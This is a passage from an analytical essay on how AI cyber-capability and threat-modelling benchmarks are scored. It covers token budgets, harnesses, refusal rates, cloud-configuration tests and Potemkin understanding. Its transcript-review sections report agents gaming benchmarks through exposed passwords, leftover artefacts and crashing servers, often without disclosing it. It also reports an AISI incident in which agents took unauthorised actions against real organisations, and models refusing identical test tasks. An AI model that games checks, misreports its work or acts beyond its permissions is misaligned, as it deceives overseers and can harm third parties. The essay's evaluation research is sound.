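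To see how much the cut-off matters, AISI and Irregular reran some of their private tasks with much larger limits. In AISI's share of the work, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubled. If $s(B)$ is the success rate with a budget of $B$ tokens and $g$ is the gain per doubling, then

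$$s(B) \approx s(B_0) + g \log_2 \frac{B}{B_0}.$$

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so $g$ is about 5.4 percentage points. The model would need a budget of 100 million tokens to gain another 5.4 points. The relation can't hold indefinitely, since a success rate can't exceed 100%, and the samples were too small to estimate the curves precisely.

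Small token budgets limit agents most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14, a larger change than most new models bring.

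A determined attacker could easily afford the larger budget. The average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and none cost as much as $60. A score at 2.5 million tokens therefore clearly understates the danger. It may still be the right score for a company that plans to run an agent on every software release and wants to keep each run cheap.

These high-budget results depend on the agents' setup as well as the number of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* explains that the agents could submit answers repeatedly and were told whether each one was correct. When the record of a run grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. The original Cybench agent, which kept only its last three rounds, would have made much poorer use of 50 million tokens. AISI did not run the security tasks without feedback, so nobody knows how much it helped.

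This kind of memory is part of the harness, and a poor harness can hide a good deal of a model's skill. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 95% on InterCode-CTF with a simple agent, compared with 29% and 72% in earlier work. The agent was also allowed several attempts per task, so the rise can't all be credited to better design.

A cleaner comparison keeps the model fixed and varies the harness. A researcher who posts as Obvious-Language4462, in a summary of *Towards CSI* (2026), reports that five harnesses running the same model each did best on different tasks out of 33 from Cybench. A system that combined them solved 19, more than any one alone. In Wiz's results, Claude Sonnet 5 also more than doubled some of its scores in a different harness. A low score from one harness is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, unless the testers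 have tried other harnesses.

### Refusals

Developers train models to decline some security requests, and some also run filters that block them. If a model refuses a share $r$ of its runs and succeeds in a share $s$ of the rest, its raw score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,s.$$

A model that refuses in 30% of its runs and succeeds in 80% of the rest scores 56%, the same as a model that never refuses and succeeds in 56% of its runs.

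In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) show how large $r$ can get. They gave eight models 20 tasks on simple dummy websites. Most did very well when the address showed a local test machine. When the same sites appeared under real organisations' addresses, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the time. The flaws were the same in both set-ups, so a score from the second would have ranked the models mainly by how cautious they were.

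Evaluations count refusals differently. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts them as failures in the raw Cybench score and reports the refusal rate alongside it. *PentestEval* (2025) reruns the task and doesn't count the refusal against the model, which made little difference because only 6 of its 648 runs ended in a refusal. BB Arena leaves the models that refuse most often out of its ranking.

Whether to count refusals as failures depends on the question. An estimate of what criminals can do with a public model should count them, because criminals will meet refusals too. An estimate of skill could instead divide the score by $1 - r$, where $r$ is the fraction of tasks refused, but this assumes that the refused tasks were as easy as the others. In PentestEval, the model refused only at the stages where it had to write or revise an exploit, which are unlikely to be the easy ones.

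Even the refusal rate $r$ can be wrong. An earlier draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 42% for Claude. The final version withdraws the figure because the "refusals" were failures of Anthropic's overloaded service.

### Reading the record, closing the shortcuts

Most of these errors leave traces in the record of a run, so reviewers increasingly read the records as well as the scores. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how AISI checks them for software bugs that made a task unsolvable and for signs that the model would have performed better with a better set-up. Reviewers can also use the records to find false successes. In Koyalwar's study, agents sometimes got in through exposed passwords or leftovers from the benchmark itself, often without reporting it, and the scoring program counted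 these as real exploits.

Since nobody can read thousands of long records, language models review them first. In the process described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models score each record against a list of known ways to cheat. The models also receive the intended solution, because without it they tended to mistake legitimate routes to a flag for cheating. People then check the cases the models report.

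Reviewers can miss cheating in long runs. Dreadnode's judge overlooked more of it in records of over 100 messages, and the average record in that study had about 111. Runs on AISI's newest range last many hours, so the problem is probably worse there. Reviewers also can't tell from a record what the model would have done without the shortcut, so testers have to run the task again with the shortcut closed to find out.

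Cutting off internet access blocks the most common shortcut, looking up answers online, but real attackers use the internet, and agents have legitimate reasons to install software or read documentation. CAISI now lets agents in security tests install packages and visit a short list of approved sites. These restrictions don't stop agents from finding answers inside the test environment. CAISI once found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that its agents could open.

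AISI had kept internet access open in its cyber ranges for realism, with the developers' filters switched off. In July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI found no harm from these actions, but its testers now have to justify internet access each time. The tighter controls make testing safer and scores harder to inflate, but the scores may understate what an attacker with an open connection could do.

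Private tasks avoid part of this trade-off because they have no published solution for an agent to look up, or to remember from training as may have happened with the original ExploitBench. But an agent can still exploit a careless scoring rule. In 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's partly private version of CVE-Bench, the agent succeeded without using the intended flaw, through tricks such as crashing the server with a flood of data. Outsiders also can't check private tasks for mistakes, so they have to trust the organisation that wrote them.

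AISI now tests models at several token budgets and looks for the point where more tokens no longer help a model complete harder tasks. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, the score is only a lower bound, and each further step costs twice as much as the last. Larger budgets also give agents more time to look for shortcuts. In Dreadnode's runs, cheating began anywhere from the first steps to the final quarter of a session, so raising the limit gives testers longer transcripts to check.

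## Threat modelling from a system's design

Having a model review a design on paper avoids most of the errors that distort flag scores, because there is no flag to look up and no attack to abandon halfway. However, someone has to judge how good the model's list of threats is.

ACSE-Eval, the set of cloud reviews that includes the image site, is a large attempt to mark such lists automatically. Munshi and colleagues built it because they thought exploitation tests left out the reasoning that cloud security depends on: how services interact, where the trust boundaries are, and how the settings of several resources combine. They cite a figure that 82% of cloud breaches began with design flaws or misconfigurations. They also suspect that many existing tasks fail to separate memorisation from understanding. The same concern now applies to ACSE-Eval, because its systems and answers have been public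 since May 2025 and later models may have trained on them.

### A hundred systems that no company runs

A security engineer started each system by asking the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a design on the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS). A software engineer reviewed the design, and the security engineer had the model revise it until it passed. Two security engineers then wrote the threat model together, and Claude put it into a standard format. Claude also wrote the infrastructure code, which the team deployed in a test environment and corrected until it worked.

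The dataset covers 146 AWS services and 115 distinct threats, in systems that range from simple web applications to ones spread over several regions. Munshi and colleagues report that experts spent over 2,500 hours on it, or about 25 per system. They report 100 systems, but their published percentages for the 12 system types fit a total of 93.

Munshi and colleagues call the systems production-grade. The code ran, but no business depended on it, so the systems probably lack the forgotten accounts and half-finished migrations that make real ones hard to review. They acknowledge that each system is a static snapshot, whereas real ones drift from their original design. They also list as limitations the restriction to Amazon's cloud and the thin coverage of industry-specific risks.

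Munshi and colleagues told each model to act as an expert in cloud security and gave it the system's infrastructure code. In half the tests, they also gave it the program that draws the system's diagram, which names every component and the connections between them. The models never saw the diagram as an image. Each test was run three times without examples and three times with three solved examples chosen at random.

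### The scores from spring 2025

The main measure is recall, calculated separately for three ways of classifying threats: STRIDE, which has six types; the OWASP Top 10, a list of ten critical risks for web applications; and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hundreds of techniques that real attackers have used. Munshi and colleagues also measured how many of the affected AWS services each model named. The table gives the results without examples, in per cent. Each cell shows the score from code alone, then the score from code plus diagram.

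| Model | STRIDE | OWASP Top 10 | ATT&CK | Affected services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.2 → 98.4 | 85.9 → 89.1 | 45.9 → 46.9 | 45.6 → 53.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.1 → 97.4 | 81.9 → 88.1 | 44.3 → 42.8 | 44.7 → 51.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.4 → 94.8 | 70.4 → 68.4 | 36.1 → 38.5 | 34.4 → 43.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.2 → 84.7 | 70.4 → 70.2 | 36.2 → 38.9 | 34.0 → 35.7 |
| GPT-4o | 60.9 → 66.3 | 42.0 → 41.6 | 17.4 → 19.1 | 20.0 → 20.9 |
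| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 56.8 → 57.6 | 39.0 → 40.5 | 17.7 → 19.3 | 23.4 → 24.3 |

These scores are out of date because all six models are far behind those of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones. GPT-4.1 already scored 98.7% on STRIDE when given three examples and the diagram, which left almost no room for improvement on that measure.

The diagram helped a little. GPT-4.1's gain of 6.2 points on the OWASP list is probably real, given standard errors of under two points, but its small loss on ATT&CK could easily be chance. The largest gains were in naming affected services, as one would expect, since the file lists them by name. Testers could check whether the connections also helped by supplying a diagram with the right components but the wrong arrows.

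Examples had a much less predictable effect. They raised GPT-4o's STRIDE recall from 60.9% to 78.8% and cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 56.8% to 32.3%. Munshi and colleagues say small models like Haiku hallucinated more when they had more to read. But invented threats can't lower recall, because recall ignores false alarms. Haiku must also have left out threats it had listed without the examples, or produced answers that the scoring program couldn't use.

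### Full marks for a checklist

GPT-4.1 scored 95.1%, which Munshi and colleagues define as the share of the experts' reference threats that the model captured. They don't say whether the model had to find each individual threat or only name the right type, so the score may not mean that it found 95 of every 100 threats the experts had found.

The difference can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the experts list eight threats to the image site, belonging to four of the six STRIDE types, and the only repudiation threat is the missing log. One model names the six STRIDE types whatever system it is given. Another studies the site and finds all the threats except the missing log.

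| Answer | Recall by type | Recall by individual threat |
|---|---|---|
| The same six names for every system | 4 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| Seven specific threats | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 |

If the scoring is by type, a list of six type names, written without any knowledge of the site, scores higher than a good review of it. A fixed list of the ten OWASP categories would also get full marks on that measure, well above GPT-4.1's 81.9%. Measuring precision would reveal that such lists are not tailored to the site, but the framework scores don't include precision.

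The published results suggest that the scoring was by type. If GPT-4.1 had found 95% of the individual threats, it should have named more than 45% of the services they affect. Some of the missing services may have been listed under different names, but the gap is large for naming alone to explain. The scores also fall as the list of categories grows from six to ten to several hundred, as they would if much of the score came from mentioning common categories. The ATT&CK result of 44.3% is therefore more informative, although it partly depends on whether a model remembers the catalogue's codes.

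### Six threats to a phone network

A model with almost no security skill has come close to the checklist score in practice. Its test originated in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2025), which asked five models to sort six threats to 5G phone networks into the six STRIDE types. A threat can belong to several types, so each model made 36 yes-or-no decisions. The reference answer has 14 yeses and 22 noes.

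The best model got 72% of the decisions right, averaged over all the prompts. This is less impressive when compared with what a model could score without reading the threats. The table includes F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

| Answer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No to everything | 61% | 0% |
| Yes to everything | 39% | 56% |
| Average of the five models, no examples or internet | 63% | 52% |

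Without help, the models were barely more accurate than a baseline that always answers "no", and their F1 was lower than that of one that always answers "yes". Solved examples and internet access raised their average accuracy to 71%. Part of that gain probably came from copying, because one of the examples closely resembled a test threat and had the same answer. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy report that every model got that threat right when given the examples but no internet access.

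*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026), a follow-up, tested eight small open models on the same six threats. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B gave one unusable answer. On the other five threats it answered yes for 29 of the 30 boxes, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 45%. When models were given no examples and each gave its single most likely answer, its F1 of 62% was the highest, above that of models eight times its size. Pourhanifeh and colleagues reduce the score in proportion to the share of unusable answers, which lowered it to 52% and out of first place, but this adjustment penalises bad formatting rather than indiscriminate guessing.

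In the same study, models that their developers had trained further on security or telecommunications text did not consistently beat the general models they were based on, which suggests that knowing a field's vocabulary is not enough to sort its threats.

In the 2025 study, almost every model classified eavesdropping on a link inside the network only as "information disclosure". The reference answer adds spoofing and tampering, which AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy call second-order threats, because an attacker can replay what they overheard. The models had received only the name of each threat, such as "Eavesdropping on F1 interface", with no description of the network, so the test shows how they label a phrase. A person given the same phrase might well give the same answer. Missing second-order threats would be a serious weakness if the models also did it when given a full design, because following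 one harm to the next is a large part of reviewing one.

Some of the answers marked wrong may be correct. Every model labelled the impersonation of a network component as spoofing, which is the usual word for impersonation. The reference answer is only information disclosure, on the grounds that this is the harm to the phone's user. Also accepting spoofing would add 2.8 points to every model's accuracy. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy acknowledge that their reference classification may not be the only correct one.

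### What text similarity measures

Munshi and colleagues used their two text-similarity measures to give partial credit, particularly for suggested remedies, which the recall scores don't cover. The one based on shared word order is called ROUGE-L. If $R$ is the length of the longest shared sequence divided by the length of the reference, and $P$ is its length divided by that of the model's answer, then

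$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}, \qquad \beta = 1.2.$$

In the earlier example, the reference is "The image store is open to the public". Adding "not" makes the sentence false, but it still contains all eight of the reference's words in order, so $R = 1$, $P = 8/9$, and the score is 95%. "Anyone on the internet can read the stored pictures" means much the same as the reference but shares only two words with it in order, so it scores 24%.

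The other measure takes the cosine of the angle between the two threat models' embeddings, the numerical representations of their meaning:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{E(X)\cdot E(Y)}{\|E(X)\|\,\|E(Y)\|}.$$

A paraphrase scores much better here, because texts about the same subject have similar embeddings. But any two threat models of cloud systems cover roughly the same subject, and in ACSE-Eval they also share a file format. When Claude 3.5 Haiku received examples along with the diagram, its STRIDE recall fell from 57.6% to 19.6%, but its similarity score fell only from 0.632 to 0.585. The highest similarity score in the study was 0.825. Comparing each answer with the reference for a different system would show how much of the similarity comes from the subject and format alone.

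Examples made answers more similar to the experts' in ways that had little to do with finding threats. When DeepSeek V3 worked from code alone, examples raised its ROUGE-L score from 61.2% to 74.7%, while its STRIDE recall fell slightly, from 94.4% to 93.7%. The examples had presumably shown it what the experts' answers looked like.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's threat models, written from code alone, had the highest embedding similarity to the reference answers, 0.798, and Munshi and colleagues conclude that they were the most "semantically sophisticated". But the score measures similarity, not sophistication, and it may be high because a related model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, formatted the reference answers. Munshi and colleagues excluded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the test to avoid bias but kept two related models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Haiku. The relationship between the models can't fully explain the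 result, though, since Haiku came last.

Embeddings also do poorly at the finer task of matching one item to another. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that reads a program's code and writes out the steps an attacker might take, about 240 per application. It then assigns each step to the ATT&CK technique with the closest embedding. A panel of LLM judges found only 29% of these assignments defensible, even though the embedding model was trained on descriptions of attacks. The figure was 63% when a language model did the whole job in a single call.

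### Tools against novices and experts

A recall of 95% means little without human scores to compare it with, and ACSE-Eval has none. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) included human baselines in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*. They gave two applications that use biometric authentication, such as face recognition, to six tools built on language models. The tools produced 56 threat models, which the researchers compared with four baselines representing the work of human novices and experts.

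The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall and worst on expert-level threats. Prompting mattered about as much as the choice of model. These results are much weaker than the 95% STRIDE recall in the other study. The two studies used different systems and models, but the stricter comparison probably explains much of the gap, because matching an expert's particular threat is harder than naming its category.

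Mollaeefar and colleagues also used embeddings to match threats, which may account for some of the shortfall on expert-level threats. An expert's unusual threat may have unusual wording, so the automatic matcher could miss a match even when a tool had found the threat.

Even a correct match may be of little use to an engineer. STRIDE can be applied mechanically, with a table of which threat types fit which kind of component. The version in the slides by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, allows two types for a user, six for a process, three for a data flow and three for a data store. The image site has one user, three processes (the content network, the load balancer and the web server), four data flows and one store, so the table yields

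$$2 + 3\times 6 + 4\times 3 + 3 = 35$$

threats, such as "the web server can be tampered with". All 35 would be equally true of any other site with the same shape. A list like this could have excellent recall against an expert's answer, and nobody could do anything with it.

Verreydt and colleagues argue that a useful threat description has to identify the design flaw, propose a remedy, explain why the threat matters, and fit the system. Language models can write such descriptions. One example describes an attacker who fools face recognition by holding up a good photograph of the user, which is far more helpful than "the user can be spoofed". But the researchers also found tools repeating common security knowledge. STRIDE-GPT, one of the better-known tools, presented "log all authentication attempts" as a threat, though it is advice. A recall score would not distinguish between these two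 outputs if both fell under the right heading.

### When the experts have missed something

All these studies treat the reference answer as the truth. But Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, point out that threat analysis has no agreed definition of done and no guarantee of completeness, and that experts stop when they run out of time or ideas.

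An incomplete reference list can make a model look better as well as worse. Suppose a system has 20 real threats and the experts list the 12 more obvious ones. A model finds 11 of those 12 and only one of the other eight. Its measured recall is 92%, but its true recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%. This is likely when models and experts learned from the same textbooks and so overlook the same threats. In ACSE-Eval, the two engineers wrote each answer together, so there are no independent lists from which to estimate how often one expert finds a threat that another misses.

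Mbaka and Tuma give people a list of threats, half of them real and half bogus, and ask which are which. This way, nobody has to know every threat, and false alarms count against the score. They designed the experiment to find out whether a diagram or a language model's advice helps human analysts, and tried it out on 41 master's students. The same format would work for testing a model.

Writing a bogus threat is harder than it sounds. In one example, an attacker without an account or privileges submits code to a repository on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. It is described as bogus because GitHub lets owners set rules that protect a branch of the code. But an owner may not have set them, so a good analyst would ask about the rules before deciding whether the threat is real.

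### Flawed applications as an outside check

Another way to avoid relying on experts is to start from a system whose flaws are already known. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two applications deliberately built with vulnerabilities for security training. AzureGoat, a cloud application, has seven vulnerabilities, and VulnBank, an imitation bank, has 63.

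The researchers compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed rules to a diagram. Both tools received the architecture, a diagram of how data moves, and a description, but not the list of flaws. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable.

| Application | Tool | Flaws covered |
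|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, two runs with extra documents, merged | 58 of 63 |
| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 |

In Adamov and colleagues' main comparison, ThreMoLIA found 65 of 70 flaws and Microsoft's tool found 39. The ThreMoLIA figure is its merged result, for which the tool had read additional project documents. With the more basic inputs, its total would be 53 of 70, or 76% instead of 93%. Ten of VulnBank's flaws were in an AI customer-support feature, and Microsoft's tool missed them all. Of VulnBank's other 53 flaws, ThreMoLIA's merged result covers 48 and Microsoft's tool 35. ThreMoLIA still performs clearly better, though its own developers chose the two applications.

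GPT-5 may have seen both applications in training, because they are public and popular with students. The researchers renamed them to make them harder to recognise, but a model could still identify an application by its structure.

The flaws are known to exist, which is an advantage over relying on an expert's opinion. However, the score is a form of recall, so false alarms don't lower it. Adamov and colleagues defend this by arguing that a threat without a matching flaw may still be valid, since there is no limit to the threats one could imagine. They remove hallucinated threats with a separate automatic check. The argument is reasonable, but a tool can still raise its score by listing more threats.

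A larger problem is that a tool given only a system's design can't tell whether the code contains a particular flaw. A diagram shows that VulnBank has a database, but not whether the programmers remembered to check user input before passing it to the database. A tool that writes "an attacker could insert commands through a form" covers that flaw if it is there, but it would write the same sentence about a bank whose programmers had been careful. If someone repaired all 63 flaws without changing the design, the tool would receive the same input and produce the same list, apart from random variation. Coverage therefore shows that a tool can predict the kinds of mistake programmers make, which is useful before anyone has written the code, but it is not evidence that the tool has detected anything wrong with this particular system.

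The method also leaves out flaws that exist only in the design. A threat model would get no credit for identifying a missing log or an overly broad trust boundary unless the application's makers had listed that flaw.

### Threat models that persuade

Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard textbook on threat modelling, worries more about readers being misled than about models' scores. In *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he examines an answer that a technology website published as a showcase and that he attributes to Claude. The prompt asked for a security audit of some code, with a threat model. Shostack calls the result a bad threat model, "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine".

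He mainly objects to how the answer is organised. Its list of assets at risk mixes things an attacker might want, ways of attacking and consequences, which makes it hard to act on. The answer also starts from assets and attackers, an approach he considers dated. He prefers to start with four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job?

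The answer did identify four serious weaknesses in the sample code, including passwords stored as plain text, and Shostack doesn't dispute them. He is also judging a single reply to a prompt that asked for easy-to-find problems. His criticism is stronger as a point about evaluation. The reply was good at spotting flaws in code but bad at organising them into a model of the system, and a reader who saw only its fluent style would probably miss the difference.

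An earlier post, Shostack + Friends Blog's *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, gives two reasons why readers are poor judges of language models' output. People take confidence as a sign of knowledge, and the models nearly always sound confident. The output is also tedious, so readers stop checking it. Pourhanifeh and colleagues saw the same confidence in their small models, none of which ever responded that it couldn't classify a threat.

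Shostack concedes that a language model might still improve security where the alternative is an untrained person or no threat model. He has commercial interests on both sides, since he sells training in threat modelling and advises IriusRisk, which sells AI tools for it.

His claim about persuasion is testable, though he doesn't test it in his posts. Mbaka and Tuma's design comes close to testing it. They expected people who trusted a language model's first answer to accept more bogus threats, and half of their participants had advice from a model. A further study could show developers good and bad threat models of the same system, equally well written, and see whether they could pick the better one.

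### Potemkin understanding

Shostack also thinks a more general objection to testing language models applies to threat modelling. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one, so a few questions are enough to test their understanding. A language model might answer the same questions correctly and still fail in ways no person would. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

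They state the argument formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that labels every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is the correct one. Let $F_h$ be the set of interpretations that humans might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ that identifies real understanding in people:

$$\text{if } f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*.$$

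A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers everything in $S$ correctly but its interpretation $f$ differs from the correct one, $f^*$. We can safely infer understanding from a model's correct answers on $S$ if the interpretations open to models, $F_l$, are the same as those open to humans, $F_h$, but nothing guarantees this.

To see whether this happens in practice, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time both when producing an example and when editing one. When classifying examples, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The reported failure rate for classification is 55% because the error rate is doubled so that guessing would score 100%.

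A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study never tested any people. This is a serious gap, because the argument depends on a difference between models and humans. Mancoridis and colleagues answer a similar worry with examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make, but a few examples can't replace a human error rate. They also tried a harder keystone, which required several correct classifications in addition to the definition, but passing it predicted later success only modestly better.

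The post also criticises the doubling and halves all three rates, to 28%, 20% and 20%. According to the study's table, only the classification figures were doubled, so the other two rates should stay at 40%. Even with its lower figures, the post accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalise badly, and guesses that people would do better.

Newer models may have less of this problem. In one test, each model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and the reasoning model o3-mini in under 2% (the published scores are double these rates). But o3-mini did no better than average on another test, in which it wrote questions about a concept and then marked its own answers. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards.

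It is uncertain whether the argument carries over to threat modelling. Shostack believes it does, but says he doesn't know what follows from that. In the 5G follow-up, some models described a threat as spoofing and then labelled it tampering, which is weak evidence for his view. Those models were tiny, though, and the failure may be ordinary confusion.

The method would carry over easily. A tester could ask a model to define a trust boundary, then show it pairs of designs that differ in one setting. One version of the image site might let visitors bypass the filter by connecting directly to the load balancer, while the other blocks that route. The model would score a point for reporting the bypass in the first version but not the second. Random guessing would score a quarter of the points. A model that recites the same checklist for every system would score none, even if it defined a trust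 boundary well.

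## Judging cloud configuration and access rights

Configuration files are code, so a program can check whether they would deploy and whether they break any of a long list of security rules, whereas someone has to judge a threat model because it is prose. Researchers have tested language models on writing configurations, reviewing and repairing existing ones, and answering questions about who can do what in a running system.

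Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at the others. A model can safely configure storage for the image site by repeating one well-known pattern. To review the site, it has to spot a bad setting among hundreds of harmless ones and judge how much it matters. To answer "who can delete a picture?", it has to combine rules from several files, or from several companies' systems.

### Counting broken rules

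Studies in which models write infrastructure-as-code (IaC) files usually grade the files with a scanner. Checkov, a widely used scanner, checks the settings of each resource declared in a file, such as a data store or a role, against its rules. If a rule requires every data store to keep an access log and an image store keeps none, Checkov reports a violation.

In *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 458 prompts to 11 models, mostly from 2025, and allowed up to five attempts to produce a valid file. The files typically had about 5 to 15 security policy violations each. About 70% of the violations had one of the two lowest severity labels, and none was critical.

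The totals also favour models that write little, because files with more resources had more violations and an empty file would have none. Files from Code Llama, an open model from 2023, had 2,227 violations in total, and those from GPT-5-mini had 3,925. Hase and colleagues had to leave out files that Checkov couldn't read, which probably helped the weaker models further.

A deeper problem is that scanner rules mostly check one resource at a time. The image site's open load balancer, for example, is a mistake only because it lets visitors bypass the content network's filter. A rule that checks only the load balancer can't catch this flaw without also flagging every other open load balancer, most of which are fine.

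### Models against human engineers

The number of violations in model-written files means little without a count from human-written files for comparison. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) gave 100 deployment tasks, 60 simple and 40 complex, to 12 model set-ups from six companies. Checkov and two other scanners checked the 1,196 resulting files, along with 634 human-written files from public repositories.

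Shaw measures density, the number of findings per resource in a file. Density is lower in larger files. Human-written files with a single resource had 4.51 findings per resource, while those with 20 or more had 1.10. Shaw therefore compared files of similar size.

| Resources in the file | Models' density relative to human files |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9× |
| 2 | 2.4× |
| 3–5 | 2.3× |
| 6–10 | 1.8× |
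| 11–20 | 2.3× |
| 20 or more | 1.4× (not statistically significant) |

Across all sizes, every set-up had 3.21 to 3.87 times the human density. Shaw concludes that switching models would not help much.

The overall ratios are probably too high, because the program that counted resources worked properly only for Terraform, the most common IaC format in the set. In two other formats it found about one resource per file, which Shaw acknowledges is an undercount. A large file miscounted this way is placed in the single-resource row and its findings are divided by one, which inflates the figures in that row, where the gap is widest. At least 163 of the 999 files in the overall comparison are not in Terraform. The ratios of 1.4 to 2.4 for larger files are more reliable.

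The human-written files are also an imperfect baseline. They were written for different tasks, and many are curated examples that may be deliberately short. Only 27–35% of the files from the leading models passed a validity check, so most of the files the scanners assessed would not have deployed as written.

### Prompts that asked for an open port

Shaw's first version stated that the prompts described only what a system should do. Lokesh Chauhan, an independent researcher, read the published prompts and found that most of them also stated the security setting. One specifies "an EC2 instance with a public IP and open SSH port", a server that anyone on the internet can try to log in to. The scanners counted the open port as a flaw even though a model that opened it was following instructions.

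Shaw confirmed the finding, corrected the paper and sorted the prompts independently. The two researchers agreed on 75 of the 100.

| What the prompt states | Prompts (Shaw / Chauhan) | Density relative to human files (Shaw / Chauhan) |
|---|---|---|
| An unsafe setting | 52 / 49 | 3.72× / 3.73× |
| A protective setting | 33 / 41 | 2.39× / 3.38× |
| Only what the system should do | 15 / 10 | 4.01× / 2.50× |

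Without the unsafe prompts, every set-up stays well above the human level, so the gap between models and humans remains. But only 10 to 15 prompts test what a model does when nobody mentions security, which is what most people would want to know. On those, the result is 4.0 or 2.5 times the human level, depending on who sorted the prompts.

Prompts that ask for protection, such as a request for "a private bucket" (Amazon's word for a store), don't test whether a model would think of it unprompted. A better benchmark would word each task in all three ways, compare the results, and give the model room to object. Shaw's instructions asked for a block of code with no commentary, so a model had little room to object to the open port.

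### Paying for more thinking

Shaw also tested whether reasoning makes configurations safer, using Claude Opus 4.6 in three modes. On the simple tasks, telling the model to think step by step made almost no difference (1.3% fewer findings per resource). Anthropic's extended thinking, a built-in reasoning mode, reduced findings per resource by 13.2%.

That result is less reliable than it looks. Extended thinking requires a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, so the test changed both at once. The differences between Opus's three modes were also no longer significant in a stricter analysis that corrected for comparing every pair of set-ups. And Opus barely used extended thinking, with a median of 29 reasoning tokens per simple task, roughly a sentence or two, and 151 per complex task, where the full answer ran to about 18,500. The test therefore provides little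 evidence about the effect of sustained reasoning.

### Access rights that have to work

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) grades configurations by whether they work. For each of 186 Terraform tasks, it checks whether the file is valid, whether a dry run succeeds, and whether the planned system meets a written policy for that task.

With access to documentation and up to three retries, GPT-4o passed 84.4% of the tasks overall but only 56% of the 25 on access rights. It passed at least 83% for every other type of service. Jouini reports that access rights had the lowest pass rate under every strategy, but in the study's own figures, the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B did worse on Lex, Amazon's chatbot service. It passed none of the eight Lex tasks and 24% of those on access rights.

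Part of the difficulty is that an access role in Terraform contains a second document in another language, and the dry run strictly checks the links between the two. The policies check whether a file delivers what the task asked for, so a role that works but grants far too much access could presumably pass. These scores are evidence about whether a model can write access rules that work, which it must do before anyone can judge whether the rules are restrictive enough.

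Difficulty labels predicted model performance poorly. GPT-4o passed 94% of the 17 tasks at level 6, the top level, and 64% of the 11 tasks at level 5, though the exact gap means little with so few tasks. The levels mostly reflect the amount of code and the number of resources, whereas the results depended more on which services were involved.

After the retries, 14 of GPT-4o's files still failed the policy check. When Jouini showed the model the text of each policy, 11 of the files passed. The policies required particular labels that were not in the prompts, such as "example" for a store. Jouini traced the other three failures to faults in the benchmark, so none of the 14 is good evidence that the model lacked skill.

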